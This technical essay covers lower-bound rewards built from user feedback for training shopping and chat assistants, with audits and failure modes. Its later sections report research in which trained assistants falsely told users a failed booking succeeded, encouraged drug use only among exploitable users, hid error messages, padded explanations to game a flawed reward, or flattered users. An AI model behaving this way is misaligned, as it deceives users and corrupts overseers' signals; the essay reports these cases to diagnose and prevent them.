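Picking the best candidate answer is also of limited use without a lower bound on its success rate. If all five candidates are poor, even the best may succeed only 10% of the time, and the shop might do better to send the question to a human. Only a lower bound can show that the best answer is good enough to send.

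Zhang and colleagues' 2024 proof includes a floor for every policy, but a shop can't use it directly. With an estimated guesser, they show that a policy's true value is at least its constructed value minus a term proportional to

$$\frac{K}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\mathcal H|/\delta)}{N}}$$

The proof doesn't give the constant in front of the subtracted term. If it were 1, then with five answers, $\sigma = 0.235$, 5,000 random answers and a logarithm equal to 10, the term would be 0.95. Subtracting that from a value between 0 and 1 leaves at most 0.05. The result describes how the guarantee improves with more data, but a lower bound for a real decision would need a direct check against true outcomes.

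### When to replace the current system

The main practical use of a floor is in deciding whether to deploy a new policy. The rule is to replace the current system only if

$$\text{floor of the new policy} \;\ge\; \text{upper estimate of the current system's value}$$

*Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020) turns this into an algorithm. The current system keeps answering while a new policy trains on the current system's log. After each round, the algorithm calculates a lower confidence bound for the new policy and an upper one for the current system. It switches to the new policy once the lower bound reaches the upper one.

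Suppose the shop checks 400 of its current assistant's conversations against completed orders and finds 240 successes. The success rate is 0.60 with a standard error of 0.024, so the upper 95% limit is 0.64. The new policy's constructed reward, 0 or 1 in each conversation, averages 0.72 over 56 logged conversations in which a random answer matched the one it would have sent. The standard error is 0.06, and the floor is

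$$0.72 - 1.645 \times 0.06 = 0.62$$

The shop keeps its current assistant because 0.62 is below 0.64. If the two true success rates are 0.72 and 0.60, this caution causes 1,200 extra failures per 10,000 conversations.

More data would fix the mistake. With 224 matching conversations and the same average, the standard error is 0.03 and the lower limit rises to 0.67, so the shop switches. If the shop picks each answer at random from five candidates, it needs about 1,120 answers to get 224 matches. Each of the two limits has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the shop can be at least 90% confident that the switch is an improvement. A shop that tests many new policies, or tests the same one every day, needs wider limits, as in the earlier example of 100 answers.

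Choosing between two policies by their lower bounds can favour the worse one. If the current assistant has a true value of 0.70 and a lower bound of 0.40, a new policy with a true value of 0.55 and a lower bound of 0.50 looks better, but switching to it would lose 0.15. A safe comparison requires an upper estimate of the current assistant's value, which a lower bound can't supply.

If the shop has no completed orders to check, it can get an upper estimate of the success rate $f$ from a feedback model. For this it needs to measure how often the model misses a success, instead of the limit on false acceptances that the floor required. Let $m$ again be the share of reactions that the model classifies as approval, and $q$ the share of successes followed by such a reaction. Approvals after successes can't outnumber all approvals, so $qf \le m$, which gives $f \le m/q$. If $m = 0.45$ and $q$ is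 at least 0.7, the current assistant succeeds at most 64% of the time, ignoring sampling error.

### How an underestimate does harm

The slack result allows a large loss if the bound undervalues all the good policies, even with no overestimates. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for something dangerous. A plain refusal is worth 1, a vague answer that gives away a little is worth 0.4, and full compliance is worth 0. Users resent the refusal, so its constructed reward is only 0.1, while the constructed rewards for the other two responses are correct.

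Every constructed reward in this example is at or below the true one, and the floor of 0.4 is correct. The optimiser still wrongly picks the vague answer and loses 0.6. Repeating the training on the same complaints will not change that choice, and subtracting a larger margin from the refusal would lower its constructed reward further. Raising that reward requires information from outside the complaints, such as the safety rule that Peng and colleagues used to correct their labels.

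A small but uneven underestimate can therefore do more harm than a large, even one. If two answers have true rewards of 0.9 and 0.6, and only the first is underestimated, by 0.35, their constructed rewards are 0.55 and 0.6 and the optimiser picks the worse answer. If both were underestimated by 0.5, it would still pick the better one.

*Generalization in offline RL* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2026) proved a related result for problems with a symmetry, such as a robot arm that should reach for a target the same way whatever the target's direction. A mildly pessimistic estimate that treats equivalent directions differently can generalise worse than a very pessimistic one that treats them alike. The pattern of underestimates depends on the data, so a log that covers some directions better than others produces uneven pessimism. A shop's log might do the same if it had thousands of conversations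 about men's shoes and only a few about women's.

Some methods lower the reward according to how far a policy departs from the one that collected the data. This is easier than estimating uncertainty, but the penalty remains even when the data contain plenty of evidence that a different policy is better. Buckman and colleagues showed that such methods may never find the best policy, even with unlimited data. In one test on a simplified version of the game Freeway, the penalised method barely improved on copying the policy that collected the data, while a method with no pessimism was close to optimal on some of the same datasets.

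The usual penalty in language model training has a similar effect. Xu and colleagues argue that it excludes good policies simply because they are far from the data. The policy they trained with PET and no penalty ended up far from the original policy.

### Pessimism and exploration

An underestimate caused by limited data should disappear once the system collects more, but a system that always picks the option with the highest lower bound may never collect that data.

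Suppose the assistant has sent answer A 100 times with 50 successes, and answer B four times with three successes. Using the same 95% margin as before, A's floor is 0.42 and B's is 0.39, so the assistant sends A. This adds data only about A, so B's floor stays at 0.39 and the assistant keeps sending A. If A's true success rate is 0.5 and B's is 0.8, the assistant loses an average of 0.3 successes per question, or about 3,000 over 10,000 questions.

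Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025) proved in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning* that such a learner's regret can grow in proportion to the number of questions. In their worst case, if the learner doesn't pick the best action in the first round, it never does.

The usual remedy is optimism, which picks the action with the highest *upper* bound. B's upper bound is above 1, so the assistant tries it and soon finds out how good it is. The bonus an optimistic method adds for uncertainty can equal the margin a pessimistic one subtracts. Sentenac and colleagues found that pessimism suits a system that will answer only a few questions after training, because there is then no time to benefit from exploration. If the system will answer many more questions than its log contains, optimism is better.

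*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) tests a neutral approach, which weighs all the plausible values of an unfamiliar action instead of assuming the worst. The simplest test had two actions and logged data for only the first, which succeeded half the time. A pessimistic learner with a large enough penalty for uncertainty always chose the first action, however good the second was. The neutral learner briefly tried the second and kept whichever was better. It earned slightly less than the pessimistic learner when the second action was worse, and much more when the second was better. On 33 standard datasets, the neutral method performed about as well overall as the leading pessimistic ones and did best on low-quality data.

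An optimiser can also explore while keeping a floor. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) describes a method that takes the optimistic action only if the system would still meet a required standard in the worst case, and otherwise uses the existing policy. Sentenac and colleagues' algorithm instead uses the option with the highest floor as its safe option and sets a budget for experiments.

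Suppose the safe answer has a floor of 0.42 and the shop is willing to give up 0.02 per question, which sets its standard at 0.40. Over 1,000 questions, the allowance adds up to 20. An untested answer with a floor of 0 could use up 0.42 of that allowance each time, so the assistant can try it about 47 times. If the new answer does well, its floor rises and each trial uses less of the allowance, which leaves room for more trials. The algorithm is purely pessimistic with no allowance and close to purely optimistic with a very large one.

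*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) found that, in simulated control tasks, more pessimism made a learner respect its safety limits more reliably but lowered its performance.

All these methods observe the true reward after each action. An assistant that learns from text doesn't, so trying an unfamiliar answer helps only if the reactions show whether it worked. This is why Zhang and colleagues' label-free method begins with random answers. These answers provide data on every candidate, so the guesser is reasonably accurate whichever one the assistant later prefers.

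More exploration doesn't remove all of that method's underestimates. In the five-answer example, the second-best answer keeps its constructed reward of 0 even with unlimited data. If the shop withdraws the best answer, the other answers all have a constructed reward of 0, and the assistant has to learn a new posterior from the remaining candidates.

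## How the bound breaks, and how to test for it

The constructed reward stays at or below the true reward only while the conditions in Zhang and colleagues' 2024 proof hold. If one of them fails, the training run can still look normal. The constructed reward may even climb faster than before, because some failed attempts now earn it too.

### When most answers are good

Suppose four of the shop's five candidate answers are right, but the designer expects only one and sets $\alpha = 1$ and $\theta = 1$. The ramp then runs from 0.625 to 1. Praise could follow any of the four right answers, so each has a posterior of 0.25 after praise and gets a reward of 0. A complaint can follow only the wrong answer, whose posterior is therefore

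$$\frac{1-0}{5-4} = 1$$

and whose reward is 1. The assistant learns to send the one wrong answer every time. Its average constructed reward is 1 and its average true reward is 0, while random answering would have earned 0.8.

The table shows how the rewards change with the number of right answers. The last column uses the ramp from 0.3 to 0.4 in Zhang and colleagues' text test.

| Right answers out of five | Posterior after a success / a failure | Reward for a success / a failure, ramp from 0.625 to 1 | The same, ramp from 0.3 to 0.4 |
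|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 0.25 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 / 0.33 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.33 / 0.5 | 0 / 0 | 0.33 / 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 5 | 0.2 / none | 0 / none | 0 / none |

With the higher ramp, two or three right answers only stop the assistant from learning, but the lower ramp overestimates failures with as few as two right answers.

Having too few good answers is less dangerous. If the best answer falls short of $\theta$, it may get no reward, but a failed answer still can't reach the ramp, because that part of the proof uses only $\alpha$.

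The average constructed reward doesn't reveal the reversal, because during random answering one answer in five gets a reward of 1 whether one answer is right or four are. The wording of the reactions does reveal it, since the reactions with the highest rewards are complaints. Reading 20 of them will expose a reversal that affects every question, but a reversal on a few questions is harder to find. Suppose 10% of questions have four right answers and the rest have one. The assistant gets every question in the 10% wrong and the rest right, and its right answers get a reward of 0.85 on average. Its average constructed reward is then $0.9 \times 0.85 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.865$, which is still below the true average of 0.9.

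Capable models make this condition hard to meet. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, sampled eight answers from a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to each of 5,584 mathematics problems. On 1,758 problems, at most three answers were right, and on 823 of those, none was. If these eight answers were the candidates, the proof's conditions would hold on only the other 935 problems, or 17% of the total. On 69% of the problems, at least half of the answers were right. Questions about shoes are easier than these problems, and current assistants are far stronger than this model.

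A designer can restore the condition by adding wrong candidates. With four more wrong answers, four of nine are right, and the posteriors are 0.25 after a success and 0.20 after a failure. The proof then holds as long as the guesser's error stays below 0.025. Adding 15 instead of four raises that limit to 0.094, but random answering then fails 80% of shoppers, up from 20% with the original candidates.

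Finding out which reactions are praise is usually easier, because success and failure are symmetric and only the labels are swapped. The designer can run a pretrained feedback model on a sample of the rewarded reactions for each type of question, and reverse the labels where the sample consists of complaints. A stricter definition of success, such as "solved without a follow-up question", also makes success rarer, but it helps only if shoppers' reactions change at the same threshold.

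### When the reaction reveals the answer

A user asks for the capital of Australia. The assistant picks Paris from five candidates, one of which is right, and the user replies "Paris is wrong". Only someone who received the answer "Paris" would write this, so the posterior probability of "Paris" given the feedback is 1, and the wrong answer earns the full reward. A plain "wrong" would have given a posterior of 0.25 and a reward of 0.

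If half of the complaints about a wrong answer mention it, that answer earns an average reward of 0.5. The reward is then no longer a lower bound, but the assistant can still learn the right choice if the right answer earns more. The choice can go wrong when some answers are mentioned in a larger share of their complaints than others. Suppose answer A succeeds 60% of the time and draws only vague complaints, while answer B always fails and 90% of its complaints mention it. A earns 0.6 on average and B earns 0.9, so the assistant sends B.

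Free text is prone to this because people usually write back to get a better answer. In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) found 101 pieces of feedback in conversations with language models and sorted them by hand.

| Type of feedback | Cases | Does it tend to reveal the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating or rephrasing the request | 37 | Sometimes, by stressing what the answer got wrong |
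| Asking for something the answer left out | 24 | Yes |
| Pointing out an error and correcting it | 18 | Yes |
| Pointing out an error without details | 13 | No |
| Praise | 9 | Rarely |

The last column is a judgement based on the types' definitions, not a measurement. By that judgement, at least 42 of the 101 cases depend on what the assistant said. The guesser in the 2024 text test was also well suited to picking up such clues, since it was prompted to say whether the feedback was consistent with a given answer.

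A designer can test for this without any labels. If reactions depend only on the question and the reward, the posterior formula limits how often even a perfect guesser can name the answer that the assistant sent. With $K$ candidates sent at random, its accuracy is at most

$$\frac{\max_a f_a + \max_a (1-f_a)}{K} \le \frac{2}{K}$$

If one answer in five is right, the guesser is correct after every success (20% of conversations) and after a quarter of the failures (another 20%), for a total of 40%. The limit of $2/K$ holds for any number of right answers, and even if some reactions are ambiguous.

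If the guesser is right more than 40% of the time on new random conversations, the reactions contain information beyond whether the attempt succeeded. When 10% of complaints name the answer, the best possible accuracy rises from 40% to 46%. With 1,000 conversations the standard error is about 1.5 points, so the difference is easy to detect. An accuracy below 40% does not prove that the assumption holds, because the guesser may be weak. Zhang and colleagues did not report their guesser's accuracy in the text test.

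The simplest remedy is masking, which deletes the words that a reaction shares with the answer. "Paris is wrong" becomes "… is wrong", which could follow any wrong answer. But masking leaves "that's in France" unchanged, and "an 8 is too small" still suggests a small size after the 8 is deleted. The designer should therefore retrain the guesser on the masked text and repeat the accuracy test.

Reducing each reaction to "approves" or "rejects" removes more identifying information. Every wrong answer then draws the same "rejects", and its posterior returns to 0.25. But this reduction needs a feedback model, and if that model misreads complaints about one answer more often than complaints about the rest, the verdict again helps identify that answer. The accuracy test can't detect this, because a guesser that sees only two possible reactions can't exceed an accuracy of $2/K$. A designer who trusts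 the verdicts could also train on them directly, without the posterior.

The 2022 method of Xie and colleagues is an alternative for systems with a fixed set of answers. It allows feedback that refers to the answer, such as "Paris is wrong", but not feedback that refers to the question, such as "I asked about Australia".

### When the reaction does not settle the outcome

Politeness breaks the full-revelation condition when shoppers thank the assistant for some failures in the same words they use for successes.

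In the earlier example, the five answers have success rates of 80%, 30%, 0%, 0% and 0%, and answer 1 accounts for 160 of the 220 successes in 1,000 random conversations. Suppose every success brings "thanks", and so does some share of failures, which is the same for every answer.

| Share of failures that bring "thanks" | Posterior of answer 1 after "thanks" | Its reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.73 | 1 |
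| 3% | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.45 | 0 |

In the third row, four failures of answer 1 earn 0.25 each, so the bound no longer holds in every conversation. But the 160 successes also earn 0.25 instead of 1, which puts the average reward far below the true average. Evenly spread politeness therefore does harm mainly by lowering the reward for good answers, and at 20% it leaves the assistant with nothing to learn from.

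Uneven politeness can make the average constructed reward too high. Suppose one of five answers is right, and shoppers write "thanks" every time they get it, but also 90% of the time they get one charming wrong answer. In 1,000 conversations with answers chosen at random, 200 thank-yous follow the right answer and 180 follow the charming one, so the posterior probabilities of these answers given a thank-you are 0.53 and 0.47. A ramp from 0.625 to 1 gives both answers a reward of 0. A ramp from 0.3 to 0.4 gives both a reward of 1 after every thank-you, so the charming answer's average reward is 0.9, although its true reward is 0.

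Sarcasm has the same effect as politeness if a person also uses the same words sincerely. If one user writes "brilliant" both sarcastically and sincerely, no decoder can tell the two uses apart without more context.

Some messages also contain two verdicts, such as "Good answer could you please continue from 17 step", which Liu and colleagues had to put in a single category. They found only five such messages among 443, so mixed verdicts are probably a small part of the problem.

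Deciding whether a message is a verdict at all seems harder. Liu and colleagues had two of their team label the same conversations as positive, negative or no feedback, and their agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a language model search for feedback in conversations they had labelled by hand. The model flagged 134 passages, but only 58 matched the hand labels. Among those 58 it never confused praise with criticism, but this is weak evidence because the data contained only nine cases of praise.

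Under full revelation, the posterior for each answer to a question can take only two values. If the posteriors are spread between those values, either the reactions are ambiguous or the guesser needs more training. If the spread remains after the guesser has had much more data, ambiguous reactions are more likely to be the cause.

### When the assistant changes after the random phase

Freezing the guesser after the random phase, as the 2024 method does, is reasonable as long as the assistant keeps choosing from the same kinds of answer. But a chatbot that writes its own answers may develop a style that was rare or absent in the random data.

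Suppose 1% of the random answers are long and apologetic, all of them fail, and the guesser overestimates the posterior of each by enough to reach the ramp. Overestimates then make up 1% of the random data. The assistant learns that this style earns rewards and uses it in 60% of conversations, so the share of overestimates among its answers rises to 60%, while rechecking the random data would still show 1%.

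More data from the random phase may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains why for ordinary reward models. If a model can't represent the true reward exactly, its best fit depends on which answers it was trained on. For example, suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words have true rewards of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A straight line fits these perfectly and predicts 0.9 for 400 words. If readers give up on answers that long, the true reward may be 0.4, and training on more of the shorter answers won't correct the prediction.

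A reward that stays below the true one can also rise above it when the mix of questions changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor's reward was a language model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct, adjusted on 1,024 labelled answers and then frozen. In training on the full set of problems, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 steps. In a separate run with the same frozen estimator on the 1,758 hard problems, the average estimate was 0.28 and the true accuracy was 0.17.

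### Auditing single cases

Running the accuracy test and reading the rewarded reactions can expose some failures, but measuring how often the constructed reward exceeds the true one requires true outcomes. The following audit needs a few hundred of them.

1. Define an overestimate before looking at the data, for example a failed answer with a constructed reward above 0.1.
2. Collect conversations from the current policy and keep those with the highest constructed rewards. If the assistant chooses answers with a reward model, keep those that the reward model rates highest.
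3. Draw 300 of these at random.
4. Establish the true outcome of each from evidence outside the conversation, such as a completed order, a stock record or an expert with an answer key. The person checking should not see the constructed reward.
5. Count the overestimates, and read each one to find its cause.
6. Report an upper confidence limit on their rate, along with the group of conversations it covers.

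Sampling from the highest-rated conversations matters because optimisation favours answers that the reward model overestimates. Suppose the model overestimates 50 of 10,000 logged conversations, all among the 1,000 it rates highest. A random sample of 300 from the whole log contains 1.5 of them on average, and none 22% of the time. A random sample of 300 from the top 1,000 contains 15 on average.

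If the true rate of overestimates is $p$, the probability of finding none in $n$ cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the upper 95% confidence limit, which is about $3/n$, or 1% for 300 cases.

| Overestimates found in 300 cases | Upper 95% limit on the rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 3 | 2.6% |
| 5 | 3.5% |

The limit applies only to the group that supplied the sample. To get a floor for the whole policy, the designer should sample from all conversations with a constructed reward above 0, since a reward of 0 can't be an overestimate, and count every overestimate, however small. If 70% of conversations have a positive reward and a sample of 300 of them contains no overestimates, the overestimation rate across all conversations is at most 0.7%. No overestimate can be larger than 1, so the policy's true average is at least its constructed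 average minus 0.007, with 95% confidence and apart from sampling error in the constructed average.

### What published audits have found

Most published audits cover rewards for mathematics, code or search, where true outcomes are easy to check. The closest to an audit of rewards built from text feedback is Kongsilp's comparison of accepted attempts with what the agent actually did. Zhang and colleagues compared only averages, in both 2024 and 2026.

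An attack that lowers the reward on average can still succeed in individual cases. *HERALD* (2026) audits rewards for systems that search a collection of documents and cite what they find. It tests whether citing a real document that the system never retrieved can raise the reward. The worst such attack lowered the reward by 0.489 on average, but it scored at least as high as the honest answer in 6.66% of cases.

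For two simpler attacks, one using invented document numbers, they found no successes in 593 questions. They reported an upper limit of 0.50% on the success rate and described the result as "no observed event below this resolution", not as zero risk. The reward was the same in both tests, so a clean audit covers only the kinds of failure in its sample. This is another reason to sample what the current policy produces.

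The outcome check can also be wrong. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines a reward given to programs that passed a set of tests. Stricter tests rejected 8.82% of the rewarded programs. A case-by-case audit of 2,821 rejected programs confirmed that close to half were wrong. The other rejections came from problems such as a faulty strict test, an invalid input or a timeout. A shop would have the same problem if it counted every returned pair of shoes as a wrong answer. Reading each apparent overestimate, as in step 5, catches these mistakes.

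*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an audit before training predicts harm during training. The researchers trained small language models to explain the decisions of access-control rules, where a program can calculate each explanation's quality exactly. They then replaced this exact reward with flawed ones, including one that checked that an explanation cited enough reasons but did not penalize superfluous ones. Models trained on this reward learned to pad their explanations, and the reward reached 0.940 while true quality fell from 0.731 to 0.667.

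A short pilot run and two measurements made without training a model together predicted the type of damage fairly well. The measurements were whether the flawed reward was too high or too low on average, and how often it scored the worse of two explanations higher. For the same amount of misranking, rewards that were too high did 2.3 times as much damage as rewards that were too low. In a second implementation the ratio was 3.2, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

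A designer still needs to account for underestimates. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Mitsuhashi and colleagues (2026) in which random false rejections did more damage than random false acceptances. Random errors give a model no specific behaviour to exploit, whereas padding earned the flawed reward every time. An audit should therefore also record successes that earned too little, and test whether overestimates share a feature that the assistant could learn to produce.

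### When to repeat the audit

An audit covers one policy, one constructed reward and one population of users, so the designer should repeat it after retraining the assistant or the guesser, or after changing the candidate answers or the kinds of question the assistant handles. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating prompts, thresholds and scoring rules as parts of the reward and recording each version. By that standard, raising $\alpha$ from 1.1 to 1.5 creates a new reward that needs its own audit.

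The same survey lists signs to watch for between audits: shifts in the distribution of scores, changes in the rejection rate, disagreement between independent checks, and high rewards with little independent support. In the shop, a warning sign would be that the constructed reward rises while the number of completed orders stays flat.

Each repeat of the audit needs new cases, because once the designer has used an overestimate to correct the guesser, finding no error in the same 300 conversations is no longer evidence about the rest. Repeated audits also need a higher confidence level, as repeated tests of new policies do. Showing with 99% confidence, rather than 95%, that the overestimate rate is at most 1% requires about 460 cases without an overestimate, instead of 300.

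Frequent training requires a lot of verification. At Cursor's pace of about one cycle every five hours, 300 verified cases per cycle would come to about 1,440 a day. To keep up that pace, a shop would need outcomes it could check automatically, such as completed orders. Otherwise, it would need to train less often.

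## When users approve of failures

An audit can find overestimates even when every model in the system worked correctly, because users sometimes approve of failures they can't see (the grounding gap). They may also approve out of politeness or because the assistant has misled them.

### Training every night on accepted attempts

Kongsilp studied how false approval affects an agent over weeks and months. A small language model attempted 30 tasks a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted. The judge was the true outcome in some runs, and in others it was the agent itself or one of the three feedback models ("readers") described earlier. There were 127 runs, some a year long.

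Most runs used WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent had to find and buy a product that matched a request. The test score was the agent's average reward, from 0 to 100, on 50 requests it never trained on. Untrained agents scored about 13. Agents whose attempts were judged by the true outcome reached about 62 within a week, and the one such run that lasted a year stayed between 55 and 64. Agents that judged their own attempts rose to 55 by day 7 but fell to 27 by day 14. Showing these agents the shopper's reaction as well didn't help, and five that saw it averaged 5 after a year.

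Kongsilp then introduced simulated shoppers who sometimes gave up politely, replied vaguely or moved on without comment. With the second reader as judge, two of five runs scored 55 and 57 after two weeks. The other three fell to 3 or below after the first night and never recovered. Each of those three had trained that night on one to three polite give-ups that the reader wrongly counted as successes. In one of these give-ups, a shopper asked for men's loafers in size 6.5, the agent bought nothing, and the shopper thanked it warmly for trying and left.

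Training on such attempts taught the agent not to buy. Untrained agents completed a purchase on 19% of the test requests, compared with 99% for agents trained on true outcomes and 4% for collapsed agents. An agent that buys nothing produces only failures, so any later approval is false too. In the three collapsed runs, 96% to 100% of accepted attempts were failures.

Even a low false-acceptance rate can let more failures than successes into the training data while the agent is still bad at its task. Suppose an agent succeeds on 4 of its 30 daily tasks, and the reader accepts 12% of successes and 3% of failures. On an average day, the reader accepts 0.5 successes and 0.8 failures. Once the agent succeeds on 27 tasks, the same reader accepts 3.2 successes and 0.1 failures a day. This suggests using verified outcomes for the first few nights, though Kongsilp did not test that.

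The stricter third reader, which first checks whether a reaction is a clear verdict, did better. After two weeks, four of its five runs scored 53 to 60, close to the 63 reached with true outcomes. The fifth had collapsed after training on a single give-up. The other four then fell to between 36 and 44 by day 30 and between 9 and 22 by day 60, while the runs with true outcomes stayed at 62.

Only 2% to 10% of the accepted attempts in those four runs were failures, but there were about two accepted attempts a day, compared with 20 or more for the true outcome. Kongsilp leaves the cause of the decline open and points out that runs with the first reader kept their gains on even fewer lessons. But those runs lasted only 14 days, and the third reader's runs had not declined by then either. Limiting a run with true outcomes to two lessons a day would show whether having so few lessons causes the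 decline.

### How much the failed lessons explain

Across 97 two-week runs, the share of failed attempts among the lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with the final score. Without the runs judged by the true outcome, the correlation was −0.61. The correlation is partly circular, because an agent that has already collapsed can supply only failures to learn from.

The first night gives cleaner evidence because all the agents started at about the same level. Of the 20 main runs that used a reader, seven trained on a failed attempt that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below. Twelve of the other 13 ended at 28 or above, and the remaining one never accepted a lesson.

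These results come from simulated users and from models with only 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, mostly with three to five runs per condition. The comparison between judges was also not entirely equal, because on WebShop the agent got a second try at rejected attempts under every judge except the true outcome. A larger model that can already complete a purchase would probably not lose that ability after one mistaken approval, but using a larger model would not help customers judge results they can't see.

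### Customers who cannot check the result

In Kongsilp's last experiment, mentioned earlier, customers could not see the company's database, and 80% of the accepted attempts were failures. The experiment used τ²-bench, a customer-service test where success depends on the final state of that database. The problem was already present in the third reader's verdicts before any training.

| Type of request | Successes the reader accepted | Failures the reader accepted |
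|---|---|---|
| Retail | 50% | 6% |
| Airline | 6% | 30% |

For airline requests, approval was more common after a failure than after a success. One likely reason is that the correct response to some of these requests is to refuse, which customers rarely welcome. The percentages are rough because the reader accepted only 34 of 292 conversations in all.

The false-acceptance bound from earlier, $(m-p)/(1-p)$, stays valid here but is useless. When the reader accepts a smaller share of successes than of failures, the overall share of approvals, $m$, cannot exceed the false-acceptance rate, $p$, so the bound is never above 0, however good the agent is. Training on the approvals without this correction would favour the failures.

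After 30 days of training on accepted conversations, the larger agent's success rate on all test tasks fell from 23% to 4%. Training on true outcomes also lowered it, to 13%. About three quarters of the training examples with true outcomes came from airline requests, which the agent found easier. It improved on those requests but got worse at retail and at telephone support, which it never practised. The effect of false approval is therefore clearest on airline requests, where agents trained on true outcomes ended at 35% and those trained on customers' reactions ended at 2%. Each type of training was run three times, with no untrained agent for comparison.

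### Why hidden results favour misleading behaviour

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed what a system learns when its evaluators see only part of what happened. Write $V(\pi)$ for a policy's average true reward and $\hat V(\pi)$ for the average reward that the evaluator believes it earned. If $E^+$ is the average overestimate and $E^-$ the average underestimate, then

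$$\hat V(\pi) = V(\pi) + E^+(\pi) - E^-(\pi)$$

Suppose training finds a policy $\hat\pi$ that looks better than the best policy $\pi^*$ but is actually worse. Since $\hat V$ is higher and $V$ is lower,

$$E^+(\hat\pi) - E^-(\hat\pi) > E^+(\pi^*) - E^-(\pi^*)$$

Compared with the best policy, the learned one must therefore cause more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. Lang and colleagues call an increase in overestimation *deceptive inflation*. Their example is an agent that installs software and hides the error messages, so the log doesn't show that an installation failed. *Overjustification* is reducing underestimation at a cost to the true reward, as when the agent tries to prove that an installation worked by printing long logs that the user doesn't want.

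A valid lower bound never overestimates the true reward, so it rules out deceptive inflation but not overjustification. For example, if the shop's assistant gets credit for a correct answer only when the shopper can see the proof, it may learn to paste the whole stock record into every reply.

A designer who knows what the evaluator sees and believes can sometimes correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this on four small artificial problems with a simulated evaluator. The usual method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three of the four, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. But if two results always look the same to the evaluator, more feedback can't show how much each is worth. In the software example, a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings don't show how much the user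 would mind that.

### When training changes what users believe

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found experimental evidence that optimising for approval can produce such behaviour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, they trained Llama 3 8B on ratings from simulated users. In one task the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error. The assistant learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip.

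In another task, users described a harmful temptation, such as drug use, and a few gave good ratings to a reply that encouraged it. Even when only 2% of users did so, the assistant learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged only them. A policy chooses its answer separately for each context, so it can exploit a small group without losing reward from the rest, and an average over all users would barely change.

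The safeguards Williams and colleagues tried were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, but in the booking task the assistant switched from lying to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity often showed no change. The researchers designed the simulated users to be exploitable, so these results show that training can produce harmful behavior, but not how often it does.

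Meta has tested the effect on real users. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* compares three versions of an assistant trained with different weights on predicted "love" reactions.

| Weight on "love" | Change in "love" reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often send a "love" reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The assistant trained with the highest weight on predicted "love" reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. The main problem was that approval was a poor measure of how helpful the assistant was. The reward model predicted approval well. Across ten earlier assistants, none trained on this reward, its average score had a correlation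 of 0.95 with the change in real "love" reactions.

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The account doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

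The update also passed its tests before release. Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI went with the users. Their approval was weak evidence because training had partly aimed to raise approval. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such doubts even when user tests look good.

### Evidence from 2026

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used a language model to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations.

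They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The flagged ones received a higher share of thumbs up than average. Approval was above average even where users had clearly adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Approval was well below average where users had acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, which they often said they regretted. Ratings therefore reflected the harm only when users had noticed it.

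This is a correlation, since Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same users would have rated a different answer. To test whether training would make the problem worse, they used a reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers to prompts designed to invite harmful influence. The reward model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing from more answers did not make harmful influence much more or much less common.

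*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that training increases flattery and false agreement when such answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. This condition fits both the result above and the GPT-4o case. For example, if 30% of the assistant's possible answers agree with a shopper's false belief, but 50% of the top-scoring tenth do, a system that keeps only that tenth raises the share of false agreement to 50%. This can happen even if agreeing answers score lower on average, so a designer should check the top-scoring answers.

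### Remedies, and which of them have been tried

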